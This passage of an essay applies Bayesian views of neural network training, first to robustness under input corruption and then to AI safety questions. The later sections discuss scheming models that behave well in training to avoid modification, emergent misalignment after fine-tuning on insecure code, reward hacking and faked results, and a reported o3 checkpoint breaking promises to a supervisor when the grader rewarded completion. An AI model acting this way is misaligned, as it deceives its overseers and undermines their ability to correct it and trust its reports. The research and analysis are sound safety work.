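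Scarce data should cause the same problem even without corruption, since 50 images can constrain at most 50 of the 784 input directions in MNIST. With 50 training images, the MAP estimate scored 66.4% on ordinary test images and HMC scored 53.4%. With 1,000 training images, they scored 90.2% and 90.3%. This may partly explain why cooling helped Noci and colleagues most on small subsets of SVHN, since they used full tempering, which shrinks the weights that a small dataset does not constrain.

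### Why cruder approximations did better

The Bayesian methods that need less compute than HMC were more robust to corruption, although they approximate the posterior less accurately. A deep ensemble avoids HMC's problem because it averages several MAP estimates, all of which have small weights in the directions that the training data do not constrain.

Mean-field inference partly avoids the spread that hurts HMC because it cannot represent correlations between weights. In the earlier example with two weights, it was far too certain about the difference between them, which the data left open. Raising its temperature would correct this overconfidence but would also bring back the harmful spread. But a dead pixel involves only one weight, so mean-field inference can and does leave that weight at its prior.

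The results for a fully connected network on MNIST fit this account fairly well:

| Method | Clean digits | Gaussian noise | Changed brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% |
| HMC, T = 1 | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% |

The exception is that mean-field inference beat the MAP estimate when the brightness changed, which the argument about unconstrained weights doesn't explain. According to the HMC study, good performance on corrupted data may be a sign that an approximate Bayesian method approximates the posterior poorly.

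### A prior based on the training inputs

Changing the shape of the prior on each weight did not solve the problem. With a Laplace prior, a convolutional network fell to chance accuracy on MNIST digits with added fog or changed brightness, while an ensemble stayed above 90%. A heavy-tailed prior still leaves a weight at a random value if the training data do not constrain it.

Izmailov and colleagues instead proposed a prior that is narrow in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary. They call it EmpCov, for empirical covariance. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the training inputs, the weights from the inputs to a first-layer unit have the prior

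$$w\sim\mathcal N(0,\ \alpha\Sigma+\varepsilon I).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. In a direction where the inputs have variance $s^2$, the prior variance is $\alpha s^2+\varepsilon$, so the weight of a dead pixel has a prior variance of $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.0001$, the 100 pixels in the example would add a variance of 0.0025 instead of 5. For convolutional layers, $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the patches. The prior uses the training pictures but not their labels. The other layers keep an ordinary Gaussian prior.

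The EmpCov prior improved the Bayesian average enough to roughly match deep ensembles for a fully connected network on MNIST and a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10. For a convolutional network on MNIST, it raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 32.7% to 58.3%, but it hardly helped with fog or brightness. Those corruptions raise the average pixel value, which shifts a filter's output by the size of the change times the sum of the filter's weights. A second prior that pulls this sum toward zero greatly improved the results on both corruptions.

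The remedy, EmpCov, also assumes that inputs matter more in directions where they vary a lot during training. The researchers altered the MNIST training digits so that ten pixels revealed the class, then tested on digits without this clue. Those pixels varied a lot in training, so the prior allowed them large weights, and EmpCov lowered the fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%.

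Wang and Aitchison point out that an older proposal, Zellner's g-prior, does the reverse of EmpCov. It gives larger weights to low-variance directions, so that every direction has the same influence on the output. They suspect that this suits problems whose informative inputs have very different scales, whereas low-variance directions in images are probably uninformative. If the training inputs never vary in some direction, the training labels provide no evidence about which prior is better for that direction.

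ShiftMatch does not change the prior or the sampled weights. It uses a batch of corrupted test images to rescale the signals in every layer so that their means and spatial correlations match those from training. At the highest corruption intensity, it raised the accuracy of the original HMC samples by 24.6 points and that of an ensemble by 12.4, after which the two performed about equally well. Evidently the sampled networks had learned enough to recognize the images, but the unfamiliar signals made them less accurate. Correcting only the input layer worked much less well than correcting every layer, so a first-layer prior like EmpCov probably leaves part of the problem unsolved. The comparison favors ShiftMatch, though, because the other methods were not given a batch of corrupted images.

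### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues, 2026) uses a spike-and-slab prior, under which each weight is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise comes from a Gaussian. A dead pixel's weight keeps its prior, but that prior now puts most of its probability on zero. If each weight has a 10% chance of being nonzero, the added variance in the example falls from 5 to 0.5, the same as under full tempering at T = 0.1. In experiments up to the scale of MNIST, the paper reports that sparse networks can be more robust to input noise than dense ones.

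Slavutsky and Blei (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, make the prior depend on both the training inputs and the new inputs, so that uncertainty grows for inputs far from the training data. They report substantially better uncertainty estimates under shift. EmpCov is instead designed to stop unfamiliar variation from affecting the prediction at all.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) tests language models, which are much larger. It uses an approximately Bayesian version of LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training small matrices added to its existing weights. After fine-tuning on one set of questions, this version had the best accuracy on five of six shifted sets, which included law, health and computer science. On engineering questions, its confidence was less reliable than a simpler Bayesian method's, with a calibration error of 20.4% against 12.8%.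 These results are encouraging for the method but provide little evidence about exact posteriors, since approximations that take little compute were also more robust than HMC on CIFAR-10-C.

### Where SGD and the posterior part

Good accuracy on familiar data doesn't validate the prior in directions that the data don't constrain. The accuracy of HMC and the MAP estimate differed by 0.3 points on clean MNIST digits and by 27 points on digits with Gaussian noise. So the choice of prior may still matter elsewhere, even though Cheng and colleagues found that four families of prior performed almost alike on ordinary test images.

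The difference between SGD and the posterior also depends on how the weights are initialized, which has little to do with fitting the data. As in the earlier regression example, SGD without weight decay leaves an unconstrained weight at its random starting value. If starting values were drawn from the prior, the weight's distribution would match the posterior exactly, but standard starting values are much smaller. Under He scaling, a first-layer weight on MNIST has a variance of 2/784, or about 0.0026, and the 100 pixels in the example would add a variance of only 0.06. Izmailov and colleagues found that SGD without weight decay was still fairly robust, and that larger starting weights made it less robust to most corruptions.

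As this account suggests, the deep ensemble agreed with HMC less often on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. It chose the same class as HMC on 91.5% of ordinary images but only 79.3% of corrupted ones. Separate HMC chains also agreed with each other less often on corrupted images, but the drop was smaller, from 94% to 86%.

This limits what we can conclude from Mingard and colleagues' comparison of SGD with a posterior, which used only predictions on 100 ordinary MNIST test digits. Pixels that are black in every training digit are nearly always black in those digits too, so two networks could count as the same function and still give very different outputs on images where those pixels aren't black.

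## From Bayesian accounts to predictions about behaviors and goals

Two networks that agree on every ordinary MNIST digit can give different answers when the border of the image is bright, because no training image constrains the weights involved. Some researchers worry that two advanced AI systems could similarly behave identically throughout training and pursue different goals afterwards. The training data would fit both equally well. If training resembles Bayesian inference, the prior determines which system we are likely to get.

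Most of the debate is about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because this serves some other aim, such as avoiding modification or gaining influence later. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the modern version of the idea in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), which describes trained systems that search internally for options that score well on their own objective. Joe Carlsmith assessed the reasons to expect training to produce scheming models in his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*.

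### Counting and simplicity arguments

Many of these reasons depend on counting. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a 2026 post, gives the general form: if we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we will probably get an X.

Carlsmith applies this to goals in his "strict" counting argument. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to get high reward, whereas a schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the current training episode, because behaving well now helps it pursue that goal later. More of the goals compatible with high reward therefore belong to schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect SGD to find a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a "hazy" version, in which he claims only that there seem to be many ways to end up with a high-scoring schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight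 until someone explains why training would avoid it.

The simplicity argument also relies on the idea that a schemer can have almost any goal. SGD could therefore produce a schemer with a very simple goal, whereas a goal like "help people in the way the developers intend" takes longer to specify. If training favors simple solutions, it may favor schemers.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, object that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. Their example is training networks to add two four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which gives about $10^{430{,}100{,}828}$ ways to assign a sum to every pair. The training set had only 992 problems. Nearly all the functions that fit those problems get almost all the others wrong, yet the trained networks generalized.

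The network can also learn solutions that generalize badly. In another cited experiment, researchers trained classifiers to fit the training data but fail on new data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly and scored below 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD passed close to many such networks but reached 98.5%.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that we should give every possible outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favor one. The probabilities then depend on how we divide up the outcomes. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", any event gets a probability of 50%.

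They are right about the strict argument. As we saw earlier, random weights give some simple functions far more than an equal share of the probability. We can infer almost nothing from the number of functions, or of goals, until we know how much probability each one gets.

### The replies

Hubinger replied that the argument should count weight settings instead. Simpler functions correspond to more weight settings, so a corrected count predicts that networks generalize and could still predict scheming. Steven Byrnes added that counting and simplicity describe the same prior, because a shorter specification leaves more bits free to take any value and so covers more cases.

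A small calculation shows how much depends on the details. Suppose a goal that takes $K$ bits to specify has prior probability proportional to $2^{-K}$, and the goal the developers want takes 10 bits. Against it are 1,000 unwanted goals that fit the training data equally well:

| Length of each unwanted goal | Odds after weighting |
|---|---|
| 15 bits | 31 to 1 for an unwanted goal |
| 20 bits | About even |
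| 30 bits | About 1,000 to 1 for the wanted goal |

A plain count would give odds of 1,000 to 1 in favor of an unwanted goal in every row. The corrected argument is sound in form but doesn't yet give an answer, because nobody knows how many bits "be helpful" takes in whatever language describes a large network's preferences.

One commenter on the essay made a related complaint. We can infer that a lottery ticket will probably lose because most tickets lose and every ticket has the same chance. If we weight goals by simplicity, it's unclear what counting them adds. Another commenter replied that the unwanted generalizations still far outweighed the wanted ones on every plausible weighting they had tried. That may be true, but it is an intuition, since no one has computed the relative weights.

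Byrnes also argued that scheming is unlikely in a random network mainly because it requires planning and deception, which random networks can't do. In a system that already has those abilities, their rarity no longer counts against scheming. He conceded that a prior that penalizes long computations would favor honesty somewhat, since a deceiver has to keep track of both the truth and its story.

The participants also discussed CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this. In Bayesian terms, only those episodes distinguish the goal "run right" from the goal "get the coin." If the prior favored "run right" by 1,000 to 1, and each episode with a moved coin favored "get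 the coin" by 2 to 1, ten such episodes would make the odds about even, and twenty would make them about 1,000 to 1 in favor of "get the coin."

Scheming is harder to fix this way, because a competent schemer would also collect the moved coins. So the CoinRun result is good evidence that networks don't learn arbitrary strange rules, but weaker evidence about goals that lead to the same behavior in every training episode.

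Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of spontaneous scheming is perhaps 0.1%. Their criticism of counting arguments doesn't support a number that low, since refuting an argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. The estimate must therefore rest on their claims about inductive biases. One such claim is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, while a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle cues. They present these claims only briefly, and assuming that a bias measured on simple functions also applies to goals is as speculative as the arguments they criticize.

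### When two goals fit equally well

Bayes' rule for two hypotheses A and B is easiest to read as odds:

$$\frac{P(A\mid\mathcal D)}{P(B\mid\mathcal D)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(\mathcal D\mid A)}{P(\mathcal D\mid B)}.$$

If two goals fit the training data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. More data of the same kind can't change the odds.

Temperature matters here even though the data fit both equally well. Suppose the prior favors A by 2 to 1. Likelihood tempering leaves those odds unchanged, because the likelihood ratio is 1 and stays 1 when raised to any power. Full tempering at T = 0.1 also raises the prior odds to the tenth power, turning a mild preference for A into near certainty, at 1,024 to 1.

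The fit also has to be almost exactly equal. The lower row of this table gives B a tiny advantage, an average log likelihood that is 0.0001 higher per example, over 10,000 examples:

| | T = 1 | Likelihood tempering, T = 0.1 | Full tempering, T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal fit | 2 to 1 for A | 2 to 1 for A | 1,024 to 1 for A |
| B fits slightly better | 1.4 to 1 for B | 11,000 to 1 for B | 22 to 1 for B |

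The 1,024 figure was calculated as if tempering acted directly on the probabilities of A and B, but in a neural network it acts on the prior density at each weight setting. If A's settings fill twice the volume of B's at the same density, full tempering changes both densities equally and the odds stay at 2 to 1. If the volumes are equal and A's settings have twice the density, for example because they use smaller weights, the odds become 1,024 to 1. So a forecaster would need to know whether a preference comes from volume or density, as well as how strong it is.

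### What a forecast would require

Predicting a network's goals this way requires a prior over goals, but existing theory describes priors over functions. In a review of research on inductive biases, Quintin Pope wrote that it is very hard to discuss biases toward values or deception in any mathematical formalism. The theory he reviewed can rank functions by how rapidly they vary, but not by how much learning them "inclines the network towards liking geese". In principle, we could group functions by the goal each expresses and add up the probabilities in each group, but no one has a procedure for grouping them.

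Belrose and Pope doubt that such a procedure would find anything fundamental. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and a goal is a label that people attach to the resulting behavior. They imagine a hospital system in which a language model proposes surgical plans and a classifier picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The classifier's score looks like the system's goal, but the plans the classifier picks depend heavily on what the language model tends to propose. They compare the score to a Bayesian update on the language model's prior over plans. If they are right, forecasters should assign priors to behavior in particular situations. Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, likewise suggests that the current vocabulary for language models may not match how training changes them.

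The forecast also requires the right temperature, because temperature can determine which of two solutions has the lower free energy, and a forecaster who guesses it wrong may predict the wrong solution. In addition, training has to behave roughly like sampling from the posterior at that temperature. The evidence that SGD does so comes mostly from easy image tasks with thousands of examples, and the match was poor when examples were few or labels were wrong. Even a very large dataset may contain few examples that distinguish between two goals, so goals could be among the cases where the approximation is worst.

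Finally, the account has to apply to modern language models, which developers first train to predict text and then adjust by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (RL). The appropriate prior for the later stages is something like the pretrained model, with all the behaviors it has already learned, rather than a Gaussian around zero.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

For one common form of RL there is an exact connection with Bayes' rule, which Belrose and Pope mention in a footnote. Developers often reward a model's answers but penalize it for moving too far from the original model. If $\pi_0(a)$ is the original probability of answer $a$ to some prompt, $r(a)$ its reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximizes

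$$\mathbb E_\pi[r(a)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),\qquad\text{with solution}\qquad \pi^*(a)\propto\pi_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}.$$

This is again the variational inference objective, with the reward in place of the log likelihood and $\beta$ as the weight on the KL term. The original model is the prior, and $\beta$ is the temperature of a likelihood-tempered posterior.

Suppose a model gives honest but incomplete answers 90 times as often as answers that fake a complete result. If the grader scores both the same, the odds stay at 90 to 1 for any $\beta$. If it scores honest answers 0.5 and faked ones 1, the odds still favor honesty by about 33 to 1 at $\beta=0.5$, but they favor faking by 1.6 to 1 at $\beta=0.1$ and by about 245 to 1 at $\beta=0.05$.

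The formula has limited use as a forecasting tool. It describes the best possible distribution, which a real training run may not reach. It also treats every prompt separately and contains no weights, but a model's behavior on prompts outside the training set depends on how its weights connect one prompt to another. And because it is a posterior over answers, it doesn't address the worry about scheming, which concerns the goals behind those answers.

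RL also breaks an assumption that supervised learning mostly satisfies, which is that the training data don't depend on the model. *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that in RL the data depend on the current policy (the model's rule for choosing actions) and change whenever training changes it. If the model never tries a strategy, the data contain no evidence for or against that strategy.

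A standard urn puzzle illustrates this. You start with two red balls and one blue ball in an urn, then repeatedly draw one at random and return it with another of the same color. Red and blue stand for two equally rewarded strategies, and each draw reinforces the one the model happened to try. Bayes' rule would leave the odds at 2 to 1 because the rewards are equal, but the long-run share of red in the urn varies from run to run, and blue ends up in the majority in a quarter of runs. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* studies such "rich-get-richer" effects in a simple model of RL, focusing on how the starting point affects the result.

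Some of the Bayesian theory may still carry over. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* replaces the loss with regret, which is how much less reward an agent gets than it would under the best policy. In its grid-world experiments, regret fell rapidly and the estimated learning coefficient rose rapidly at phase transitions. This is encouraging for agents trained from scratch in small worlds, but they are very different from a language model trained on much of the internet.

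### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, without any warning to the user. The models then gave harmful advice and acted deceptively on topics unrelated to programming, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. On a selected set of unrelated questions, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training data instead asked for insecure code for a computer security class.

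The usual explanation is close to Bayesian. A model trained to predict text learns to imitate many kinds of people, or personas, and fine-tuning shifts the weight toward those who would have written the new examples. The persona selection model, a recent account of how developers' training shapes an assistant, develops this idea. Here is a version with made-up numbers:

| Persona | Prior | Insecure code, ordinary request | Insecure code, request for a class | Posterior after ten ordinary requests |
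|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful expert | 98.9% | 1% | 90% | Almost 0 |
| Malicious in everything | 1% | 90% | 90% | 91% |
| Malicious only in code | 0.1% | 90% | 90% | 9% |

Ten examples of insecure code written in response to ordinary requests practically rule out the helpful expert. The two malicious personas fit these examples equally well, so the odds between them stay at the prior 10 to 1. If the ten requests instead ask for insecure code for a class, the probabilities of all three personas don't change, because a helpful expert would supply the code too. The account therefore explains why the same insecure code had such different effects depending on the request.

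But the broad result depends entirely on the assumption that general malice is more common in the prior than malice confined to code. Someone who assumed the opposite would have predicted narrow misbehavior, and I know of no one who had measured the two before the experiment. A literal update in this table would also leave the model malicious about 91% of the time after 6,000 examples, not 20%, so the account needs further assumptions about how a persona affects individual answers. The account explained emergent misalignment only after it was observed.

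Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues then investigated why models learn the general behavior more easily. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice and found that the models also gave harmful answers on other topics. To get a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to add a penalty for changing its answers elsewhere. The general solution reached a lower training loss than the narrow one for a weight change of the same size, and adding noise to the weights damaged it less.

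Both measurements have a natural Bayesian interpretation. Under a Gaussian prior centered on the pretrained weights, a smaller change has a higher prior density, and robustness to noise suggests a larger volume of good settings nearby. A posterior should therefore favor the general solution. This explains the result better than the personas alone do, because the researchers measured the relevant quantities instead of assuming them. But the explanation still came after the result, and the researchers had to train both solutions to measure them, just as Wang and Murfet needed a network for each of their two parenthesis rules.

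The persona account predicts that training on a narrow set of good behaviors should make a model better in general. People can test this prediction in advance. If narrow good behavior failed to spread under conditions where narrow bad behavior does, proponents of the account would have to explain the difference through the prior.

### Reward-seeking in a reasoning model

RL rewards whatever the grader scores highly, so a model might learn either to do the task or to please the grader. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, point out that the two are indistinguishable as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. This is an example of the equal-fit problem, and they distinguish the two by changing what the model has learned about the grader.

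They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented articles, textbook pages and similar documents. In one set, the grader prefers some feature and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers its opposite. In the other set the preferences are reversed. The grader gap is the difference between the two copies in how often they show the feature:

$$\text{gap}=\text{rate}(\text{grader wants it, other party doesn't})-\text{rate}(\text{other party wants it, grader doesn't}).$$

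If the model ignored both parties, the gap would be about zero. The preference was put in documents instead of the prompt because a capable model may recognize a preference stated in the prompt as a test.

The researchers applied this to several points in an RL run of OpenAI's o3 that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. They started with harmless coding habits, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as RL went on, while its preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. So RL had not simply made the model more responsive to authority in general.

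They then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then faced a task it couldn't finish without that tool:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents changed the odds of the behavior by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one. Some of the contrast in the raw rates may come from the documents making honesty more prominent in general, since both versions lowered the early checkpoint's rate of broken promises well below its starting point.

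The researchers also checked the method on models whose aims they knew. Their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describes three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b that they trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version consistently favored the party it had learned to please. In a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests, the average gap on one coding habit rose from 33 to 86 points.

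*Physics of RL*, which preceded the o3 result, used a toy model to argue that more diverse RL should make reward-seeking more likely, because thinking about reward helps in every environment, while a trick for one environment helps only there. With enough diversity, reward-seeking could become dominant in the toy model even if its prior probability was very low. This argument, which includes a prior, predicted the general direction of the o3 result, although Højmark and colleagues followed one run over time and did not vary the diversity of its environments.

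However, the forecast came from the dynamics of RL, and a posterior would behave differently. Suppose reward-seeking has a prior probability of one in a million, and the alternative is a separate trick for each environment, each with a prior probability of 1/2. If both explanations fit equally well, they become equally likely at about 20 environments, because $2^{-20}$ is about one in a million. Making reward-seeking a thousand times less likely a priori adds only about ten more environments. In *Physics of RL*, the boundary is close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic, so each thousandfold drop multiplies the required diversity by roughly the same factor. An experiment that varied the number of environments could in principle distinguish these two relationships.

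The trend in o3 is also hard to reconcile with the simplest Bayesian prediction. If a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one had scored equally well throughout, more RL should not have changed the odds between them. Either they didn't score equally well, perhaps because the grader sometimes rewarded work the developers wouldn't have wanted, or the training did something other than sample from a posterior. Højmark and colleagues support the first possibility by noting that graders are imperfect and that tracking the grader works across many environments. Their explanation is compatible with a Bayesian account but doesn't depend on one.

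The finding may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, but the effect did not appear. The two training runs differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which difference matters. It is still evidence against assuming that RL automatically produces reward-seeking.

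### How traits spread

Two studies from late 2026 describe changes during RL without assuming that training is Bayesian. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, borrow the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Give every answer a trait score $s$, for example 1 if it agrees with a user's hint and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\omega$ be the answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. If the score of each answer stays fixed, the average trait level changes by exactly

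$$\Delta T=\mathbb E[\omega s]-\mathbb E[s]=\operatorname{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

where the averages are over the model's answers before the step, and $T$ is the trait level, not the temperature. Say 20% of answers agree with the hint, and a step multiplies their probability by 1.2 and that of all other answers by 0.95. The trait level rises by 0.24 − 0.20 = 0.04. It rises even if the reward has nothing to do with hints, as long as agreement happens to be more common among the answers that training reinforces. Soubki and colleagues call this hitchhiking.

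One experiment used a small model, with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, in which everything could be calculated exactly. The experiment rewarded only quality and varied how strongly an unrewarded trait was correlated with quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint suggesting an answer, which was correct between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. The reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. To measure sycophancy, they changed an incorrect hint and recorded how far the model's answers followed it. Over 100 training steps, the sum of the estimated covariances closely tracked the measured change in sycophancy.

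Bayes' rule is a special case of this equation, with $\omega$ equal to the likelihood divided by its average. The equation also holds for any other update that only reweights existing answers, so its success is not evidence that RL is Bayesian. Nor is it quite a forecast, because calculating $\omega$ requires the model from after the training step, when one could measure the trait directly. To predict a trait in advance, one would have to know which answers training will reinforce.

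*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, aims to identify the training pressures that make a trait more common. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes those pressures quantitatively, and they tested it on several RL pipelines and models. Knowing those pressures would be more useful to a developer than a general prior over goals, because developers can change how they train. The framework didn't need a Bayesian account, but it still involves a quantity much like a prior, because selection can only amplify what the model already does at least occasionally.

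### What Bayesian reasoning is still good for

The experiments give little support for numerical forecasts. In the two-goal example, the prior was known, but uncertainty about the temperature alone left the odds between 2:1 and 1,024:1. Current Bayesian theory can't justify saying that training has a 90% chance, or a 0.1% chance, of producing a schemer.

A more modest use seems justified. Before adding examples to a training set, developers can ask whether the system they fear would have produced them as readily as the system they want. That was not true of the moved coins in CoinRun, and a few of those examples were enough. Insecure code written for a security class was as likely to come from either system, and training on it did no harm. A schemer or a skilled reward-seeker would also produce most ordinary examples of good behavior as readily as the system developers want, so there is little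 reason to expect more of them to help. Developers can predict the direction of an effect from this rough comparison of likelihoods, without a temperature or a full prior.

By the same reasoning, whatever determines the prior also matters. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* observes that reward leaves a model's motivations largely undetermined, and proposes influencing which motivations the model tries out during RL. If two motivations earn the same reward, changing how often each one appears at the start may be easier than finding a reward that separates them. Wang and Murfet's experiment with parentheses comes closest to a success for the more ambitious theory, because they used estimated learning coefficients to change which of two equally good rules small networks learned.

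Researchers can also measure some of these preferences instead of deriving them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They report that salient features of the environment influenced how the agents generalized. A table of such results would work like an empirical prior for similar agents, though nobody yet knows how far it would extend to language models.

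For an existing model, a test in which the candidate goals lead to different actions is more useful than a better prior. Højmark and colleagues built such a test by giving copies of the same model opposite information about the grader. A model might still recognize the test, but a gap of 78 points is evidence about what that training run produced, whether or not SGD samples from any posterior.
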